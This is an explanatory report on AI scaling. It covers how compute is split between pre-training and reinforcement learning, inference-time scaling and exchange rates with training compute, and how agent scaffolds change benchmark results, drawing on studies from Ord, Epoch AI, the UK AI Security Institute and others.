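To learn how best to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, researchers have to repeat both stages many times, which is too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, and then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the reinforcement learning stage, the models tried to solve chess puzzles and were rewarded only if they found every move of the solution.

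With small total budgets, the best single-attempt scores came from devoting nearly all of the budget to pre-training. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues estimated, from a formula fitted to all the runs, that the best share was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice.

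Pre-training also affected how much the models improved with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of puzzle practice, and those that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in practice compute. Shen's team found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

The exact shares may not apply to a frontier model, because even the formula's largest budget, 10^21 FLOP, is less than a thousandth of the compute needed to pre-train the reference model. The more useful result is that the two stages depend on each other, so a developer who neglects pre-training gets less from reinforcement learning.

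The chess results are different when a model gets 16 attempts at a puzzle and needs only one success. Reinforcement learning improved this best-of-16 score in the smallest of the four models tested this way but barely changed it in the larger ones, and more pre-training often helped more. This is partly because the score can already be close to 100% before reinforcement learning. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% greatly helps someone who wants one answer, but adds less than three points to the best-of-16 score.

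Some researchers conclude from such results that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Shen's team found that this was mostly true for easy puzzles, where training strengthened right moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, training sometimes strengthened right moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

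Cheng and colleagues found similarly mixed results in language models given 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems than the base models on a single attempt but fewer within 1,024. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, maths training raised both of Qwen's scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts.

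Cheng's team also compared the strategies the model used before and after training, in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That doesn't prove the strategy was new, because the base model might have used it if it had given more answers.

Meta, a frontier developer, reports a more favourable result in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Single-attempt and best-of-16 scores both rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps. Meta takes this to mean that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. But these scores are for problems the model trained on, whereas the chess study used new puzzles. Meta also reports smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Because Meta measures reinforcement learning in steps instead of FLOP,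 outsiders can't compare its rate of improvement with other results.

### Why early growth is cheap

Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which is 1% of the reference model's pre-training compute. The table shows how total compute changes as this stage grows.

| Reinforcement learning compute (FLOP) | Growth from the start | As a share of pre-training | Total training compute (FLOP) | Growth of the total |
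|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 1× | 1% | 1.21 × 10^24 | 1× |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 10× | 10% | 1.32 × 10^24 | 1.09× |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100× | 100% | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.98× |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 1,000× | 1,000% | 1.32 × 10^25 | 10.9× |

If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, each row brings the same improvement. The first improvement adds 9% to the total training compute and the second adds 82%. The third requires 5.5 times the total the developer had used by then.

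Ord argues that leading developers can continue this growth only a little further before it sharply raises the total cost of training. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much, and he expected that developers could afford only one or two more tenfold or hundredfold increases.

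This argument is about cost, so it would hold even if performance were nowhere near a ceiling. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, its compute can grow only about as fast as the budget. Epoch AI replies that better methods could make each tenfold increase in compute worth more. It thinks such progress has probably occurred since o1 and o3, largely because developers now have better and more varied practice tasks. The table shows the cost of the compute but not its value, which can change from year to year.

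Ord also guesses that it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from one whole GPT number, which is a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. This estimate is much weaker because it combines a rough exchange rate between training compute and compute per answer with the slopes from OpenAI's charts, and errors in the two would multiply.

### Information per unit of compute

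Ord offers a possible reason for the poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the model can learn something from every token. The reference model's predicted loss of 1.955 nats means that a token carries an average of 2.8 bits of information that the model could not predict. In reinforcement learning, the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to find out whether one attempt succeeded. That result carries at most one bit, and much less if the outcome was predictable. At a success rate of 1%, it carries an average of 0.08 bits.

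At 8N FLOP per token, 1% of the reference model's pre-training compute is enough for about 1.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The rewards from these attempts contain at most 1.5 million bits, while the pre-training text contains about 5.6 trillion. Pre-training therefore supplies nearly 40,000 times as much information per FLOP. If each attempt took a million tokens, as a long programming task might, the ratio would be 100 times larger.

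The comparison exaggerates pre-training's advantage, because much of the information in text is useless to a model. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1.817 of the 1.955 nats are irreducible. Counting only the reducible part shrinks the gap from nearly 40,000 times to about 2,700 times. Bits also vary in value, as Ord acknowledges. Whether a program passed its tests is almost always relevant to a developer who wants a model that programs better, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom is.

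Cheng and colleagues have a theory of how so little information could have a large effect in reinforcement learning. They treat solving a problem as two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out, and argue that training mainly changes the choice. If a pre-trained model already knows eight ways to approach a type of problem, three bits are enough to identify the best one. In their experiment, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On this view, reinforcement learning works because pre-training has already supplied most of the skills. This fits the finding that better pre-trained chess models gained more from practice.

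The information gap doesn't fully explain the shallow slopes either, because a constant loss of efficiency would only shift the curve sideways. The slope falls only if each additional unit of compute yields less information than the last, which happens when developers move on to tasks that need longer attempts.

Ord suspects that the lack of information mainly limits how broadly a model improves. A model can become extremely good at the tasks it practises without the wide range of other improvements that more pre-training brought. Cheng's results partly support this. Maths training improved maths scores in both Qwen and Google's Gemma, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

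### Equal pre-training, unequal models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much models with similar pre-training can differ. They collected test scores for about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed, and compared it with the scores of base models.

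Base models were close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but far behind on difficult maths problems and on following instructions. Post-training here includes imitation and preference training as well as practice on checkable tasks, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the difference.

For four of the six tests, the best score at a given amount of pre-training compute hardly changed from one period to the next, but in maths it kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period they studied, the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the hardest maths problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These models are the same size but may have used different amounts of training compute, so longer pre-training and better data probably also contributed.

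Two models can therefore have the same size, training text and pre-training compute and still differ greatly in ability. Total training compute can also obscure the difference, because in the budget example a model with a hundred times as much reinforcement learning has only twice the total. Doubling compute in pre-training would be a minor change, but on Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning doubled the AIME score. Comparing two models requires a separate compute figure for each stage, even for someone who regards both stages as the same kind of scaling, as Dario Amodei does.

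Developers have begun to scale up reinforcement learning between minor versions of a model. Meta said it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, a coding-focused update to version 1.1, and also made the practice environments more varied (quoted in Willison, 2026). Any improvement in the model's coding could come from either change.

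## More computing per answer

A trained model can give better results if it does more computing for each answer. This is called inference scaling, and it increases inference compute without changing the parameters. For the reference model, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and one of 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^16, which is still only a sixty-millionth of the compute used in training.

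Extra compute can go into one attempt at an answer or into several separate attempts. Within one attempt, reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, can reason for longer. A model can also revise a finished answer. In both cases the later work builds on the earlier work, so a model that starts badly may never try a different approach. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the poorer results of repeated revision, compared with separate attempts, to this lack of exploration.

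Separate attempts avoid the problem because each one starts afresh. Some method then has to choose between them, such as a vote for the most common answer or a checker that tests each one. In search, which combines the two approaches, a checker scores unfinished solutions step by step, and the software continues only the promising ones. With parallel agents, several copies of the model use tools at the same time, on the same task or on different parts of it.

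Most of these ideas are older than today's reasoning models. *BatchParScale* (2026) recounts that Wang and colleagues introduced voting over several chains of reasoning in 2023. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found cases where extra inference compute improved results more efficiently than a larger model did. The same year, Brown and colleagues showed that the chance of getting at least one correct answer could keep rising as the number of attempts grew very large.

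### Picking the right attempt

That chance is called coverage, and it is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly include a right one, but taking a vote among them will tend to produce the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more likely.

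The benefit of extra attempts depends on how accurate the checker is. If a model gets a harder question right once in a hundred attempts, then with a perfect checker it has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and a 99% chance after 459. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, only about half of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes. If it accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the figure rises to 91%.

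Experiments have found the same limits. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites studies in which coverage kept rising while results from voting and learned checkers levelled off. Checking also uses compute that could have gone into more attempts.

Making many attempts therefore works best for formal mathematical proofs and programs with automatic tests. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that where answers are easy to check, up to six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. Where answers are hard to check, the limit was 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute. In these estimates, easy checking did not reduce the inference compute needed to replace each order of magnitude of training compute, but it let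 inference replace more training compute in total.

### Straight lines and rising bills

Charts of inference scaling usually put the score on an ordinary vertical axis and the compute on a logarithmic horizontal one. OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME scores, for example, showed accuracy rising from about 20% to about 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference compute. The points lie near a straight line, which makes progress look steady even though each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. If an answer costs one cent at 20% accuracy, it costs about ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%, so the second 30 points cost ten times as much as the first.

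Ord examined such charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He compared o1's line with results from Brown's team, who ran models repeatedly and kept the best solution. Those results also looked straight between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line can't show that a model's reasoning works better than repeated attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did better, but OpenAI's published data gave little evidence either way. He would count a steeper line or a higher ceiling as clear evidence of progress.

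The axis can also hide large differences in cost between models. In early results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people, OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than o1. But the most expensive o3 setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Ord (2025) put the cost of that o3 setting at about $3,000 for a puzzle that a person would solve for $3. The estimate for the cheaper o3 setting later rose from $20 to $200 a task, and Ord presumed that the estimate for the more expensive one had risen tenfold too. Because the chart had no o1 and o3 results at the same cost, it was weak evidence of how much the model itself had improved.

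Steeply rising costs matter less when one answer is valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, but leaves open whether such spending thresholds exist.

### Scores at different token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much scores depend on the computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts the software told them whether each answer was right.

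The table shows the average gain from raising each test's usual published budget to the AISI limit. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest. The last two columns compare two ways of using the same total number of tokens. In those columns, a task counts as solved if any answer was right.

| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
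|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

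Tokens matter in software despite the small gains there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Most of that improvement came within the range that published evaluations already use. On HealthBench, however, every model levelled off within its usual small budget.

Ten short attempts look best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but this scoring assumes that someone can recognise the best answer. On most of the tests, scores fell when McFadyen's team counted only the first or last submission instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. A person with an unanswered expert question rarely has a perfect way to check answers. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems,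 and three of the newest models did worse there with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The token budget affects results even more in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so an evaluator's total cost depends mainly on the number of runs.

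AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the leading models on AISI's narrow security tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Small budgets cut off long tasks first because longer tasks need more tokens: thousands for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Newer models also gained more from the larger budget, so progress looks faster when models are tested with more tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

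More reasoning does not always help. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* cites a study of agents in which a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and test.

### Better training or longer answers?

Reasoning models have had more training than their predecessors and write much longer answers. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the effects of these two differences by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had trained further to make 3.7. He used data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

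Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with different reasoning budgets, so its scores form a line when plotted against the number of tokens. Ord extended this line to the older model's token count. The gap between the two models at that point is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
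|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had estimated a roughly even split for the same pair of models. It credited training with all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains with extended reasoning off. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, which Ord's method corrects for. The two splits also use different units, a compute-equivalent gain for Epoch AI and percentage points for Ord.

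The main objection to Ord's split is that training makes long reasoning useful. His method measures what the trained model gains from more tokens, but not what the older model would have gained from them. In the extreme case where the older model would have gained nothing, longer answers would add 28 points on MATH if counted after training and none if counted before it. Averaging over both orders, as a Shapley value does, gives 20 points to training and 14 to longer answers. This raises training's share of the total gain from 18% to 59%, though the scores are the same.

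Ord acknowledges this dependence, writing that training taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. His argument is mainly about cost. Whatever made the 28 points on MATH possible, getting them requires paying more for each answer.

Epoch AI replies that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. It agrees that these tasks often need long answers, but doubts they will stay expensive, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

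Ord's evidence is also narrow, covering one pair of models from one company on three tests of mathematics and science. He says that comparing successive reasoning models would matter more. The AISI results offer part of such a comparison. With equal token budgets, newer reasoning models usually solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, so longer answers alone cannot account for the progress since the first reasoning models. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pre-training or data.

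### An exchange rate between training and inference

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other:

effective OOMs = pre-training OOMs + 0.7 × inference OOMs

Ord's estimate of 0.7 draws on earlier work, including that of Villalobos and Atkinson, which suggested that a tenfold increase in inference compute is often equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude. His figure is near the middle of that range.

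Suppose the reference model uses 100,000 tokens per answer instead of its usual 1,000. Inference compute grows by two orders of magnitude. Under the rule, this is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, so the model should perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with that much compute would have five times the parameters and five times the training text, or 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

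The larger model costs more to train but reaches the same level in 1,000 tokens:

| | Reference model, long answers | Larger model, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute per answer | 2 × 10^16 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP |

Training the larger model takes an extra 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP, but each answer then takes 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP less. The larger model therefore uses less compute in total, including training, after about 1.5 billion answers. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would reach that number in about two weeks. A laboratory with a few thousand difficult questions would use less compute with the smaller model.

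This result is sensitive to the exchange rate. At a rate of 0.5, the hundredfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to only a tenfold increase in training compute, and the matching larger model uses less total compute after about 560 million answers. At a rate of 1, it is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, and the break-even point is 6.6 billion answers.

The calculation also assumes that every question needs the long answer. Users can save long reasoning for hard questions, but a larger model uses more computing for every answer. If one question in ten needs 100,000 tokens and the rest need 1,000, the break-even point rises to about 24 billion answers. If fewer than about one in 25 needs the long answer, the larger model never breaks even.

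Counting 2N operations per token errs in the other direction, because it leaves out the attention mechanism's extra work on long texts. The larger model would therefore become the more efficient choice sooner than the example suggests. The calculation also leaves out the computing needed to train the reference model to reason at such length, and without that training the rule may not apply to it.

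Recent evidence for the rule is rough. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best models from two groups whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the group with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed 111,300. The paper gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would imply an exchange rate almost exactly matching Ord's 0.7. But the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which implies a rate of about 0.86. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth a 53-fold increase in training compute instead of a 25-fold one. The groups may also differ in methods and data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training compute.

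No single rate will suit every task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench. Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the tests it examined, and little benefit on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

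The rule also stops working if the increase is too large. Under the rule, 10,000 times the inference compute would make the reference model equal to one trained with about 630 times as much compute. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found these plateaus in models from every period he studied, although newer models could usually benefit from more tokens before reaching one.

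Within its range, the rule implies that the reference model with 100,000 tokens and the larger model with 1,000 would get the same score, despite a 25-fold difference in training compute. Conversely, AISI measured a time horizon of about 40 minutes for one recent model with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours for the same model with 50 million. Without knowing the inference budget, readers can't use a score to place a model on a scaling curve for either training or inference. The token count alone is not enough, because ten attempts with a perfect checker and one long attempt can use the same number of tokens but measure different things.

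## Scaffolding, the software around the model

A language model only turns text into more text, so it depends on the scaffold to open files, run programs and feed earlier steps back to it. A developer can improve the scaffold without changing the model's parameters, as GLM-5's developers did when they blanked out old search results.

Two published estimates of how much scaffolds matter seem to contradict each other, but most of the conflict disappears once they are in the same unit and it is clear which models and scaffolds each one compared. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold, which it calls a harness, often matters more than the choice between leading models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in its results.

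### One pass through a coding task

SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a real software project and describes a change to make. One task concerns a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the program cannot read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder without the ending ".app". An attempt goes roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles the prompt from the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. The simple scaffold mini-swe-agent offers only one tool, a command line.
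2. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that searches the project for the code that reads names. At this point the command is only text.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the model's output and runs it in an isolated copy of the project. Mini-swe-agent stops any command that takes longer than 30 seconds.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, often dozens of times.
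5. When the text grows too long, many scaffolds cut old results or replace them with a summary. The model no longer has access to whatever they removed.
6. If a command fails or the model's output makes no sense to the software, the scaffold returns an error message and the model tries again. Some scaffolds also run tests and send back the failures.
7. The attempt ends when the model declares the work finished or time runs out, which in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is after 50 minutes. Separate software then runs hidden tests on the changed code.

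These choices affect how a model works on a task. Dan and colleagues compared mini-swe-agent with two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, that add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. For each of the three models they tested, the odds of success were about twice as high in runs where the model checked the code after its last edit as in other runs with the same scaffold. A scaffold that prompts the model to run a final test might help, although the runs that reached a final check may have been going well anyway.

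### Separating the scaffold from inference compute

A scaffold that lets a model work for longer also uses more inference compute. To separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the extra compute, an evaluator can test the same model under two scaffolds with the same number of tokens. Any remaining difference in results comes from how the scaffolds used those tokens.

Two scaffolds can get similar results with different numbers of tokens. The open model Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of the tasks with Pi and 97.5% with mini-swe-agent, a difference small enough to be chance. It used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3, however, used roughly the same number with every scaffold.

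The fixed-budget test fails when the comparison of budgets depends on which tokens are counted. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents, compiles resource figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With GPT-5.3 Codex, a scaffold called Mux read a median of 239,000 tokens per attempt and wrote 5,700. Another, Terminus 2, read 58,000 and wrote 20,500. Mux scored ten points higher, using about three times as many tokens in total but only about a quarter as many output tokens.

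A scaffold's effect can also depend on the token budget. A function that summarises old text does nothing in a short attempt, but a very long attempt may be impossible without it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests with 30 million tokens relied on such summaries. At that budget, the scaffold makes the extra inference compute usable, so the gain comes from both the scaffold and the compute. A token budget also doesn't count work done by ordinary software. For example, running a project's test suite uses no tokens until the model reads the output.

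### An early estimate in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express the benefit of scaffolds and similar techniques as compute-equivalent gains. They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model using a technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had taken ten times as much compute to train, the technique's compute-equivalent gain was more than 10×.

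Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques including prompting, fine-tuning and methods of choosing between answers. Most had gains above 5×, and some had gains above 20×. The results ranged from no gain, for a model that had a translation tool but translated no better, to more than 3,900× for teaching a model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many scaffolds, because a model without one could not attempt the task. For example, a bare language model cannot play Minecraft, so there is no baseline to scale up.

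Davidson and colleagues' clearest figure for a scaffold is for LATS, which explores several solutions, tests the code and learns from failures. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 10× increase in training compute. But LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute. Under Ord's rule of thumb, that increase alone would be worth about 21 times the training compute, so the scaffold may have contributed only a way to use the extra tokens.

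The estimates are also old, and come from models that had not yet learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step produced smaller gains in more recent models.

### Large gaps and near ties

Some of the widest recent gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests the same models with several scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite its results on a small set of software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% with HAL's generalist scaffold. The generalist scaffold also lowered GPT-5's score by 34 points, from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48.

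Results that Guo and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, suggest that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. The table excludes scores that developers reported with their own private scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
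| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |

The trend is weaker than it looks. The gap tends to be wider for models tested with more scaffolds, and it is widest for the model tested with six. Reasoning settings also varied. Still, mini-swe-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, scored within a point of the much more elaborate OpenHands when both used Opus 4.5.

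Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows no such convergence. Among 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Different teams submitted these results to a public leaderboard, so their prompts and budgets may also differ. Newer models made at least as large a difference. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, the score rose from 35.2% for GPT-5 to 64.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

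A scaffold that works well with one model can work poorly with another. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9% of the 39 tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold but only 51.3% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, at the same reasoning setting. With Opus 4.6, however, CORE-Agent was the best scaffold and solved every task.

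A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while failing different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode. It failed seven of the 39 tasks with each scaffold, but only one task with both, so the results differed on 12 tasks (31%). If the two sets of failures were unrelated, about one would overlap by chance.

The scaffold may not have caused all 12 disagreements. Opus 4.5 had extended reasoning on with OpenCode and off with CORE-Agent, and it was run only once with each. Two runs with the same scaffold would probably have disagreed on some tasks too. The logs are better evidence that scaffolds change how a model works. Opus 4.5 took 62% of its answers from an image of a chart when it ran in CORE-Agent, and 3% when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

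Dan and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of the group, with three open models, three scaffolds and 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

They then calculated how much of the variation in success and failure each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and the pairing of model and scaffold 0.4%. None of these factors explained the remaining 65%.

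### Why the studies seem to disagree

The 0.3% is a share of the variation in single attempts, each of which counts as either a success or a failure. An average over hundreds of attempts varies much less, because luck and differences between tasks largely cancel out. A scaffold can therefore change the average success rate a good deal while accounting for very little of the variation in single attempts. Even the fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would account for only about 12% of that variation.

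Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured averages. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5.0. Both experiments can be expressed in both units:

| | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
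|---|---|---|
| Differences between average scores: scaffold | 88% | 9% |
| Differences between average scores: model | 3% | 80% |
| Differences between average scores: pairing of the two | 9% | 11% |
| Variation in single attempts: scaffold | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The last row shows how much the unit matters. The study that describes scaffolds as decisive would have reported 0.7% if it had used the other study's measure. But the first two rows still point in opposite directions, which has to do with what each team chose to compare.

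Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds meant to differ. The weakest scaffold did not shorten long texts, retry after errors or check the work. Dan and colleagues compared three working coding tools and included one model, Inkling, that was clearly weaker than the other two models. Without Inkling, the models' averages would differ by only 0.9 points, no more than the gaps between scaffolds.

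Overall, the evidence suggests that replacing a poor or badly matched scaffold can bring a large gain, while the choice between adequate ones often matters little. It is less clear how far this applies to strong models on harder tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks or more, so a better scaffold could add little. Terminal-Bench still shows wide gaps between scaffolds.

The smaller experiment also has two weaknesses. It fixed the number of steps instead of the number of tokens, and its most elaborate scaffold checked the work at every step, so part of the gain may come from extra inference compute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stress that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

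### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on the same games.

The scaffolds differed in what earlier work they kept available to the model. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes the model had written. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

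The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the other cost $26,000, so more inference compute does not explain the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that where both scaffolds solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when the reasoning setting was "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

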